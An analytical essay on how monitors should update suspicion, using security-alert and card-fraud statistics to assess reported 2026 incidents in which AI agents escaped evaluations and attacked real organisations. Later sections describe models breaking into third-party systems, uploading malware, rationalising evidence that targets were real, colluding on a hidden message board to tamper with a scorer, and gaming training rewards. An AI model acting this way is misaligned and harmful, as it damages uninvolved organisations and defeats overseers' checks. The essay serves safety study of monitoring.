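The centre's later forensic work showed that network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 attacks. Yang and colleagues could discover this only because the centre had evidence besides the alerts. They caution that a research centre with an open network differs from a company behind a firewall, and that they saw only the centre's network alerts. Similar measurements are scarce. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the low base rate a primary driver of alert fatigue, but its recent operating figure is the same 0.01 percent from a single organisation.

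### Tired analysts and nervous ones

Much of what is known about the analysts themselves comes from interviews. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21, from seven centres. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives. The figure in the title is one analyst's estimate, and Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that it refers mostly to benign triggers, in which legitimate activity matches an alarm's rule. One centre had a customer that sold a "drop table", which an analyst took to be a folding table. Each sale set off an alarm for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. The centre couldn't switch the rule off, because a real attack would look the same.

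Knowing what the customer sells would fix this alarm, but a more sensitive detector wouldn't. At another centre, the team spent time investigating a flood of strange network traffic that came from a new security tool nobody had told them about. A monitor of AI agents would have the same trouble if a developer started moving a database without telling the monitor. Such information changes the likelihood ratio of an alert, because it makes the alert much more probable when nothing is wrong.

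The interviews also describe both errors a monitor can make. Analysts who work for outside customers tend to pass on too many alarms, because they fear looking incompetent or being fined if they miss something. The people who receive those alarms may then stop responding. In 2013, a new detection tool at the American retailer Target detected malware that thieves were using to steal customers' card data. Target's team in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who did nothing. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had turned that feature off. Alahmadi and colleagues say security teams commonly do this because they don't trust tools with many false alarms to act alone.

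Analysts can judge an alarm correctly without understanding what caused it. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at a European centre six cases based on alarms from their own workplace. The analysts correctly judged whether the alarm was real in 83 percent of their answers, but only 39 percent of their explanations gave the actual cause. Neither expertise nor self-confidence predicted who would explain a case correctly. The study is small, but the gap matters for later updates because a reviewer who clears one alert for the wrong reason may wrongly clear the next one for the same reason, and a reviewer who blames an adversary for a broken tool will become more suspicious of the adversary instead of the tool.

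### Scoring the host instead of the alert

If few alerts are real, acting on each one is expensive, and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from this dilemma and proposes "waiting-time policies" for responding to signals. Many security teams now use a related approach called risk-based alerting. Each alert adds to a risk score for the computer or user involved, and analysts investigate the highest scores first. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic may each be too minor to act on, but together on one computer in one day they suggest that someone has installed malware and is stealing data.

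*Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of computing such a score on eight sets of alerts. The table gives each method's average AUROC with its best time window.

| Basis of the score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Severity that the rule's author assigned | 0.72 |
| Number of alerts on the host within a minute | 0.81 |
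| Number of different rules that fired within an hour | 0.87 |
| Rarity of the alert within a day | 0.48 |
| Lack of a regular daily pattern | 0.57 |
| Weighted combination, tested on unseen data | 0.92 |

Counting the different rules that were triggered worked better than counting alerts, probably because a faulty program tends to trigger the same rule repeatedly, while an attack with several steps triggers several. This is a simple way to allow for alerts that aren't independent. If an AI agent reads a password, disables a log and contacts an unknown server, those three alerts should raise suspicion more than thirty alerts about the same password file would. Rarity worked very well on one set of alerts but was close to useless on average. Actions that the monitor has seldom seen before are often harmless.

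In the data set with the lowest share of real alerts, 44 of 9,186 were real. The top tenth of the combined ranking contained 43 of them, while ranking by severity would have put about 29 there. Being in the top tenth multiplied the odds that an alert was real by about 10. This greatly reduces the analysts' work, but about 95 percent of the alerts in that tenth were still false. If only 1 alert in 10,000 were real, as in Illinois, the same increase in odds would mean that about 0.1 percent of the alerts in the top tenth were real. Seven of the eight data sets came from artificial networks with simulated users, and the attack in the eighth was staged, so results in actual use could be worse.

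The scores used a time window in which more distant alerts count for less, with their weight falling steadily to zero. A window with a sharp edge would make a host's risk drop suddenly when a cluster of alerts passes out of it. The best window included alerts both before and after the one being scored. When Uetz and colleagues allowed only earlier alerts, the combined AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.75. A monitor should therefore rescore an action after seeing what follows it, and may need to raise its estimate for something it let through half an hour ago. Rescoring comes too late for an irreversible action, so the monitor has to delay the action or decide on weaker evidence.

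An attacker who knows the window's length can spread out the steps so that they never appear together in the same window. Uetz and colleagues think this is harder than it seems, because a single step often triggers several rules at once.

### Repricing a card after one alert

A card issuer can treat a customer's account in a similar way. It scores each payment on the amount, the shop, the country and velocity, which is the number and value of the card's recent payments compared with the customer's habits. One odd payment changes how the issuer judges the next one. Instead of approving or refusing a payment outright, the issuer can ask for extra verification, such as a code sent to the customer's phone.

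The figures in this example are made up. Suppose 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. A large purchase from a foreign electronics shop is 20 times more likely if a thief has the card than if the owner does, so the probability of fraud rises to 2 percent. Ten minutes later the card is used for another such purchase. This multiplies the odds of fraud by only 5, because a travelling customer may well shop twice. The probability is now 9 percent.

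Approving a fraud costs the issuer $400, and refusing an honest customer costs $20 in lost business and goodwill. Verification costs $1 in time and annoyance. Honest customers pass it 95 percent of the time, and thieves pass it 5 percent of the time. The issuer refuses anyone who fails. The table gives the expected cost of each choice.

| Payment | Probability of fraud | Approve | Verify | Refuse |
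|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | $0.40 | $2.02 | $19.98 |
| First odd purchase | 2% | $7.85 | $2.37 | $19.61 |
| Second odd purchase | 9% | $36.40 | $3.73 | $18.18 |

Without verification, the threshold formula C / (C + H) implies that the issuer should refuse any payment with a fraud probability above 4.8 percent. With verification, it should approve payments below about 0.5 percent, verify those between about 0.5 and 46 percent, and refuse only those above 46 percent. A cheap and informative check therefore lets the issuer respond to much weaker suspicion while refusing far fewer honest customers.

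The probability of fraud rises from 9 to 66 percent if the customer fails verification after the second purchase, and falls to 0.5 percent if the customer passes. This is still five times the starting level, since a few thieves also control the victim's phone. The probability falls the rest of the way as the two purchases drop out of the velocity window. Waiting is fairly safe when a thief has to hurry, because the card stops working once its owner notices the theft, but it is less safe against a thief who keeps the stolen number for later.

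When the issuer confirms a fraud, it cancels the card and sends a new one, which can start with a clean score because the stolen number no longer works. Restarting an AI agent's session justifies resetting its suspicion score only if the suspicious behavior came from something in that session, such as a planted instruction. A habit or hidden goal of the model would still be present in the new session.

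Verification is informative because the customer usually knows something that the thief doesn't. An AI agent's equivalent is asking the user for approval, but this helps only if the user checks the command. Anthropic's testers approved about 86 percent of dangerous commands. If people approve nearly all harmless ones, an approval multiplies the odds that a command is dangerous by roughly 0.9, whereas passing the card check multiplies the odds of fraud by about 0.05. A monitor that reset its suspicion to normal after each approval would therefore lower it far too much.

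### Exclusions that nobody removes

When a detection rule raises too many false alarms, a security team often adds an exclusion, which makes the rule ignore a certain program or account. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) traces what happened to such exclusions over nine years in SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. In one case, a rule raised an alert when someone deleted important scheduled tasks. Upgrades of Microsoft's antivirus program also deleted and restored those tasks, so the maintainer excluded every machine account. The decision was sensible, but the rule included no date or condition for reconsidering it.

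Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Among the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended up ignoring more than at the start and 37 ended up ignoring less. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran estimate that about 87 percent of exclusions are still in force three years after they are added. About three-quarters of the removals happened within the first year, and hardly any happened after two years.

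Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions persist because people usually review a rule when it raises an alert, and an exclusion stops those alerts. Excessive suspicion can therefore lead to complacency, since a rule that fires too often ends up permanently ignoring some activity. Exclusions on the only rule for a particular kind of attack lasted just as long as those on rules with backup. However, there were only 71 exclusions on rules without backup, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

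Some of these blind spots are easy to exploit. Among exclusions that name a file or folder, 64 percent would apply to any program given the right file name, with no special access needed. The study covers a shared collection, so it doesn't show how individual companies change their own copies. It also used an automatic test to measure exclusions, and a hand check by one of its two authors confirmed 83 percent of the cases the test found. Many of the exclusions that remain may still be correct.

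A user who tells a coding agent's monitor never to ask about a certain command again is also adding an exclusion. In effect, the user permanently sets that command's likelihood ratio to 1, although the only evidence is that the command has been harmless so far. The developer could let such permissions expire, or keep recording the excluded actions without raising alerts and check a few of them at random.

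### Learning only from the cases someone checked

A card issuer has two main ways to learn which payments were fraudulent. Its investigators check some of the payments flagged by its fraud-detection model, which gives quick answers about a few cases. Customers dispute other payments when they notice them, which can take weeks. Until then, an undetected fraud looks like an honest payment in the data. If customers report half of all frauds within two weeks, a model trained today on last week's payments will treat most of the unflagged frauds as honest.

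Computer security teams can also wait a long time for answers. The team at the Illinois centre noticed about two-thirds of successful attacks on the same day, but the investigations that followed took 53 days on average.

Slow answers do the most damage when opponents change their methods. Suppose an issuer faces 1,000 frauds a month, and its model catches 90 percent of them while raising 1,000 false alarms. Thieves then switch four-fifths of their attempts to a new method that the model catches only 10 percent of the time. There are still 1,000 frauds a month, but the model now catches 260 instead of 900. Alerts fall from 1,900 to 1,260 a month, and confirmed frauds fall by 71 percent. Someone who saw only these figures might think that fraud was declining and cut the number of investigators.

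Retraining on the investigators' findings won't necessarily fix this, because they contain few examples of the new method. If the issuer also treats every unflagged payment as honest, retraining will teach the model that the new method is safe. The inspectors in New York had a similar problem with the buildings they no longer visited. Customers' complaints partly solve the problem for card issuers, since customers have a reason to read their statements. An AI developer may have no such outside reports, especially of harm that is meant to stay hidden.

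The other remedy is to check some unflagged cases at random. In the theory of continued monitoring, checking activity that seems safe was worthwhile because of what the monitor might learn. In practice, it can take many checks to learn much. Suppose a model flags 1,000 of a million payments and misses 700 frauds among the rest. A random check of 1,000 unflagged payments would find 0.7 frauds on average, and none about half the time. If it found none, the share of missed frauds would probably be below 0.3 percent, but there could still be as many as 3,000 of them.

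The issuer can do better by checking suspicious payments more often and weighting the results to correct for that. Suppose 300 of the missed frauds are among the 10,000 payments that came closest to a flag. Checking one in ten of those payments finds about 30 frauds, and each counts as ten. The other 400 frauds are scattered among 989,000 payments. Checking one in a thousand of those finds 0.4 frauds on average, and each counts as a thousand. The estimate is right on average, but in most months the checks on the second group will find no fraud and the estimated total will be too low. The issuer should combine the results of many months before relying on them.

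Random checks work only if the person checking can recognise the harm. A cardholder can usually tell whether she made a payment, but a reviewer may pass cleverly sabotaged code. The random check would then fail to reveal that the monitor had missed the sabotage too.

### AI agents at Uber

Uber has applied several of these methods to AI agents. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes Uber's monitor, which had been running for over ten months and processed more than 10,000 agent sessions a day. A language model first screens everything and passes on whatever might be suspicious. A second model investigates these cases and can look up the source code of the tools the agent used, descriptions of known attacks and the company's policies. These lookups provide the kind of context that analysts need to recognise a benign trigger.

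In a test with 42 malicious and 260 harmless tasks, the monitor caught 67 percent of the attacks and raised no false alarms. Zero false alarms in 260 tasks is consistent with an actual false positive rate of up to about 1.1 percent, or around 115 false alarms a day at Uber's volume. In service, the monitor found hundreds of cases, in 26 categories, of passwords, keys or other credentials accidentally leaving the company's network. Exposed keys are much more ordinary than successful attacks, so these finds are weak evidence of how well the monitor would catch an attacker.

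Uber also built a filter that stops passwords and keys from leaving the company. Of its 212 detections, 206 were correct, a precision of 97.2 percent. Its precision is probably high because its target is narrow and fairly common, and because someone can check whether a string is a password. A developer might get similarly reliable flags for other specific actions, such as deleting backups, even if it can't get them for bad intentions.

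### Thousands of frauds, few or no adversaries

An issuer has a steady supply of confirmed fraud cases. With 1,000 of them, it can estimate the share it catches to within about 3 percentage points. At the Illinois centre, network alerts could have revealed 7 of 11 successful attacks, or 64 percent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31 to 89 percent. Developers have few or no confirmed cases of strategic AI adversaries in ordinary use, so they can't estimate the catch rate from operating data.

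A developer can still estimate the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is how often harmless agents set off an alert. Millions of ordinary sessions provide this rate, as long as adversaries are rare enough not to distort it. If an alert appears in 1 harmless session in 10,000, its likelihood ratio can't be higher than 10,000, because the probability that an adversary sets it off is at most 1. If it appears in 1 harmless session in 5, the ratio can't be higher than 5. The developer can therefore avoid overreacting to common alerts without knowing how an adversary behaves. The data don't set a lower limit, because an adversary might never set off the alert.

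The issuer's second advantage is that it can measure its losses in money. It knows what a typical fraud costs and can count the customers who leave after a refusal, so it can adjust its thresholds until the total loss stops falling. Each missed fraud is small and more occur every month, so it can also learn from its mistakes without losing too much. A developer can adjust its monitor in the same way for overeager agents, whose mistakes are frequent and mostly repairable. But for an adversary that might act only once and do great harm, the developer has to choose a value for H, the harm of a missed attack, before it has seen one.

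## Deployed AI systems and the incidents of 2026

An AI developer's records consist mostly of sessions in which its monitors found nothing serious, plus a few incidents that somebody noticed. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published enough about both to show how much one can conclude from such records, and how each organisation changed its views when something went wrong.

### What zero alerts rule out

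In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents that its staff use. A language model reads almost every session, including the agent's chain of thought, and people review the more serious cases within 30 minutes. Over tens of millions of sessions, the monitor raised no alerts at the highest severity level and about 1,000 of moderate severity, many of them set off by OpenAI's own red-teaming (staged attacks that test the safeguards).

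Suppose there were 20 million sessions. If the monitor were expected to catch more than three highest-level cases among them, the chance of it catching none would be below 5 percent. If it catches none, the upper limit on all such cases, including those it misses, is therefore about three divided by its catch rate.

| Share of cases the monitor catches | Upper limit on cases in 20 million sessions | As a rate |
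|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 1 in 7 million |
| 50% | 6 | 1 in 3 million |
| 10% | 30 | 1 in 670,000 |
| 1% | 300 | 1 in 67,000 |

A monitor that never recognised such cases would also raise no alerts, and then there would be no limit at all.

OpenAI had some evidence about the catch rate, because its monitor flagged every case that employees had independently reported. If employees had reported 20 cases, for example, flagging all of them would suggest a catch rate above 86 percent, but only for misbehaviour an employee would notice. The red-teaming could also help, because the share of staged attacks that the monitor caught directly measures how well it detects attacks of that kind. A developer should still remove the red-teaming alerts before estimating how often agents misbehave on their own.

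Slightly less than 0.1 percent of the traffic, mostly from unusual setups, was outside the monitor's coverage. The table doesn't apply to this traffic, which could be nearly 20,000 of the 20 million sessions. The table's figures also depend on the sessions being independent. If every copy of a model had the same hidden goal and was waiting for the same opportunity, millions of quiet sessions would be hardly more reassuring than a few, as with the patient adversary's clean record.

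### Weeks without a known incident

In March 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which examines Anthropic's case that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to commit sabotage with catastrophic results. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of its capabilities.

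The lack of dramatic demonstrations is probably the better evidence that the model's abilities are limited. Many users test what a new model can do, and they have good reason to publish the results. This evidence was also useful because Anthropic's own case was weak. METR found that the company's main evidence for the limits of the model's abilities was a small survey of employees.

The lack of incidents is harder to interpret. If a dangerously misaligned model had only a 10 percent chance of causing a major, publicly known incident within those weeks, a quiet record would reduce the odds of such a model by a tenth. METR didn't estimate that chance, and it complained that Anthropic had never said how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would be compatible with dangerous goals. Without such a figure, nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio for a week with or without incidents.

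In January 2026, before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, an early version of the model broke into a third party's systems during a hacking exercise. Anthropic discovered this only in August, so METR could not have known about it when it made its statement about public use. That statement was still correct, but the absence of known incidents did not show that none had occurred.

### Harm among flagged sessions

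When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it also compared flagged sessions from real use. Serious harm the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. This agrees with the experiment in which auto mode's classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than people did.

But Anthropic didn't assign users to the two modes at random. People who keep manual approval may do so because their work is riskier, which would make auto mode look better than it is. People who choose auto mode may give the agent longer and harder tasks, which would have the opposite effect.

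Looking only at flagged sessions adds another problem, because the share that are seriously harmful also depends on how many harmless sessions are flagged. Suppose each mode had the same number of sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful. If 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automatic ones were flagged, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent, even though the two modes were equally safe. If Anthropic assigned users to modes at random and compared harm per session, it would avoid both problems.

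### Six runs in 141,006

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Other developers had reason to update their own suspicion because they ran similar tests on similar agents. Searching old logs was also a small burden compared with missing a break-in.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude models ended up attacking real organisations. The company began searching for incidents on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. It found the three incidents in six of the 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In each incident, Claude had to break into a fictional company's systems to retrieve hidden data. The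 prompt said that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open.

Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the end of July, and neither had noticed the attack. Anthropic could not have relied on the victims to report attacks it had missed, as a card issuer can rely on cardholders to report fraud.

In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that the search had left out, though it also had internet access. The fourth incident, from January, was in that set. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

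Finding all four again is some evidence that the wider scan worked. However, four successes out of four are consistent with a catch rate as low as 47 percent, and these were easy cases in that Anthropic already knew about them. At that rate, the scan could well have missed a few more incidents. The result is much stronger evidence against hundreds of similar incidents than against one or two.

### From operational failure to biased reasoning

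In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. In its view, the models had been misinformed about their surroundings and had then done what the exercise required. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, named two alignment failures, motivated reasoning and recklessness, but said the investigation was unfinished. By September 9, Anthropic had concluded that biased reasoning and recklessness contributed to the incidents, and that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

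Those statements could not support the July conclusion, because a model looking for an excuse to continue would write the same thing as one that honestly believes it is in a simulation.

Anthropic made progress by running a test whose result would depend on which explanation was correct. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public collection from which most Python programs are installed. If it did so only because it thought PyPI was simulated, evidence that PyPI was real should have stopped it. Anthropic added such evidence and reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the plan. The model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88 percent of reruns, up from about 11 percent, but it still acted outside its test environment in about 45 percent of them. Only an explicit statement that the target was a live system on the public internet reliably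 stopped the upload, and even then the model sometimes looked for a simulated site to upload to instead.

In another test, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results that the model had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, only 1 percent of the model's actions were followed by a clear statement that the system was real.

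That gap probably overstates the bias. During the incident, the model had read a prompt saying that it had no internet access, while the fresh copies saw each result without that context. Someone who starts out 99 percent sure of being in a simulation should still believe it after one sign to the contrary. If each sign is twice as likely on the real internet, it takes seven independent signs to make the real internet the more likely explanation. But Mythos 5 saw far more than seven signs over nearly 1,900 actions. It explained each one away separately, so its doubt did not accumulate.

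Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake by assuming that its target, which it recognised as a real company, was part of the exercise. In reruns, it accessed the company's systems about two-thirds of the time, and more evidence that the company was real did not change this. A notice that access was forbidden cut the rate to 23 percent, and a direct instruction from the user cut it to zero. The two models therefore needed different corrections, although they had done much the same thing.

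The third model, an internal research model, stopped its attack once it recognised that its target was a real company. In July, Anthropic cautiously took this as a hopeful sign because the model was the newest of the three. When Anthropic later reran the model from that moment for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5 percent of reruns. If every further ten actions gave another independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions 43 percent of the time. If its decisions were closely correlated, it might never stop. In either case, the original stop was weak evidence that the model had a good disposition.

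The September diagnosis is still Anthropic's own. Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks, but METR doesn't appear to have published anything on these incidents by early December. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October review for METR, relied solely on Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

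### Rare overall, common in the wrong situation

The four incidents involved seven runs out of 481 million transcripts, or about 1 in 69 million. The first three involved six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 24,000. The rates differ by a factor of almost 3,000, mainly because the model had no opportunity to attack anyone in so many of the larger collection's transcripts. About 98 percent of the transcripts in that collection showed no sign of internet access.

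The rate rises much further when the situation more closely resembles the incidents. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately enabled. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent). With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 11 to 35 percent.

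Anthropic also simulated the conditions behind its own incidents, using a task that a model could finish only by going outside the exercise's stated limits. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of 150 runs, such as planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system.

This figure is probably too high for real use, because another AI ran the simulation and tried to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, Mythos 5 also correctly wrote that at least part of its surroundings was fake. However, it had written much the same thing while attacking real systems, so these statements are only partly reassuring.

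The rates are compatible because they answer different questions:

chance of harm = chance of the situation × chance of harm in that situation

Suppose that 1 session in 100,000 gives an agent an impossible task and a way around its limits. A developer that expected harm in 1 percent of these sessions learns that 20 percent is more realistic. The overall rate of harm rises from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 500,000, so an ordinary session is still very unlikely to be harmful. But a monitor that recognises the dangerous situation should now start from a prior of 20 percent, before the agent has done anything odd. If it applied the overall rate to every session instead, it would start from 1 in 500,000 even in the dangerous ones and would barely react to them.

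The monitor also has to identify what makes the situation dangerous. The common feature appears to be a task that the model can't finish within the rules, whether or not it involves hacking. When Anthropic gave the models ordinary software tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking the boundary of their test environment, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59 percent of runs. This suggests that developers can also reduce the first factor in the formula by avoiding such tasks. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that every exercise is solvable, and to state the limits as instructions instead of claims about the environment that may prove false.

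The agent's recent actions are also part of the situation. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to stay within its assigned targets, the model stopped in 90 percent of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40 percent if three of its own turns followed the reminder. A monitor should therefore keep a higher prior for the rest of the session, even if the agent obeys the first warning.

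### From one copy to the others

Copies of a model have the same training, so one copy's behavior is evidence about all of them. Suppose a developer is 99 percent sure that its model misbehaves only 1 percent of the time when it faces a certain temptation, and gives a 1 percent probability to the model misbehaving half the time. If the first copy to face the temptation misbehaves, the odds of the higher rate rise 50-fold, which raises its probability from 1 to 34 percent. The expected chance that the next copy will misbehave in the same situation rises from 1.5 to 17 percent.

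The same incident is reassuring if 200 copies had the same opportunity to misbehave and only one did, because the better model would produce exactly one such case 27 percent of the time, while the worse one would almost never produce so few. An incident report is therefore hard to use if it omits how many copies had the same opportunity. The Institute's figure of 9 out of 43 is more informative than a longer account of a single run.

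This reasoning assumes that the copies act separately, but in the Hugging Face break-in they did not. METR and the safety research organisation Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other were sharing an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). According to Redwood Research, the experiments had launched tens of thousands of agents from several models.

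If there were 20,000 agents, 3.5 percent of them joined the attack, compared with 58 percent of those on the message board. The 700 participants did not all decide independently, since hundreds followed a method that one of them had found, so neither figure shows what an agent would do alone. Even if only 1 agent in 10,000 would start such an attack, there is an 86 percent chance that at least one of 20,000 will. Once other agents can copy the attack, the risk depends more on the most willing agent than on the average one. A monitor that detects one participant should immediately become more suspicious of every agent that could have been in contact with it.

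The agents' most common stated reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. They tried to hide their cheating from the scorer but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. This is closer to a strategic adversary than anything in the Anthropic incidents, because the agents chose their behaviour according to how they thought it would be checked, though they apparently wanted only a good score. As with Mythos 5, the agents' written reasons may not be their real ones. The investigation also covered little beyond the week of July 7 to 13, although Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May.

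### From one model to the next

Successive models are less closely linked than copies of the same model. In March, METR thought the changes between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 might be large enough that the older model's good behaviour gave no strong assurance about the newer one. Anthropic's simulations show that bad behaviour doesn't reliably carry over either.

| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave its test environment in the software tasks |
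|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

A monitor who had seen only the earlier models would have badly underestimated Mythos 5 in the hacking exercise, and one who judged Mythos 5.1 by its predecessor would have overestimated the danger in both settings. A model's own record can also mislead if it comes from a different situation. For example, Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its test environment in the software tasks, yet it did severe harm in a third of the hacking runs. Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact order of the models, because the results depend on details of the AI that ran the tests.

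Knowing what changed in training would improve such predictions. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with and one without practice on impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The version without this practice scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen before, and employees found this version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers that a mistake. The tests were too noisy to show whether the two versions were equally safe, and Anthropic had a specific reason to expect a difference.

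### Pausing and restoring access

A developer that has found a problem must also decide when to trust the system again. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, it kept looking for ways around restrictions where earlier models would have given up, and OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this. Some of its steps looked acceptable individually but led to an outcome nobody would have approved.

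OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that evaluates a session as a whole and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access, and on July 20 it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since then.

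OpenAI had changed both the model and the monitoring, which is a better reason to lower suspicion than the passage of time. The replays are weaker evidence, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards with such failures in mind.

How much the quiet weeks add to the evidence that the repair worked depends on how often serious circumvention happened before the pause, which OpenAI doesn't report. If it had happened once every two weeks on average, four quiet weeks would be 7 times as likely after a complete repair as after no repair. If it had happened once every two months, they would be about 1.6 times as likely.

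The quiet weeks also covered only internal use. The day after OpenAI published this account, it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which had happened during an evaluation. The account may have been accurate, but it did not show what OpenAI's agents were doing elsewhere.

After the break-in, OpenAI deactivated the main model involved and cut off access to it, even for its own researchers. This stops the model from doing further harm, but it also prevented METR and Redwood Research from rerunning it with changed evidence. Anthropic had discovered the weakness of its own first diagnosis through such reruns. A developer could keep such a model available for closely guarded experiments without redeploying it.

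Anthropic decided what to pause more by the situation than by the model. It stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped internal ones, and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, but customers could still use Claude for ordinary work. This fits the evidence, since the incidents had greatly raised the chance of harm in hacking exercises but hardly changed it for tasks like editing a spreadsheet. Anthropic had made an even smaller correction in February, when it saw signs that a model in training was learning to earn rewards without doing the assigned work. It discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy. A developer doesn't need to be sure that something is wrong when the correction loses only a few days of training.

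### True flags that reviewers dismissed

Anthropic also reported a case of too little suspicion. Its models learn partly by practising in training environments, some of which have flaws that reward cheating. Automated monitors flag suspect environments, and human reviewers check the flags. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

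This case shows that a habit of doubting alarms can be wrong when problems are common. It doesn't show that reviewers would dismiss a real attack, because the flags concerned training environments and not the actions of agents. During a month-long freeze that began in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use and reinstated them only after fixing them. If 1 environment in 10 is flawed, and a monitor catches 80 percent of the flawed ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the sound ones, 64 percent of its flags are correct. A reviewer who has learned to distrust alarms about rare events would dismiss most of those correct flags.

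Workload may also have contributed. Anthropic was producing new environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to decide on every flag. Dismissing a flag let work continue immediately, while the harm from a wrong dismissal would appear much later, in the behaviour of a finished model.

Flawed training environments can do a lot of harm. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of them to see their effect. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic found that this model carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs, while none of the company's current models did. Anthropic suspects that flaws it failed to remove contributed to its own incidents, though it hasn't found a single root cause. An undetected flaw can affect every copy of the trained model, so even a fairly weak flag should be investigated properly.

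Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. It hasn't said what share of the dismissals were wrong. A second reviewer could estimate that share by rechecking a random sample of them without knowing what the first reviewer decided.
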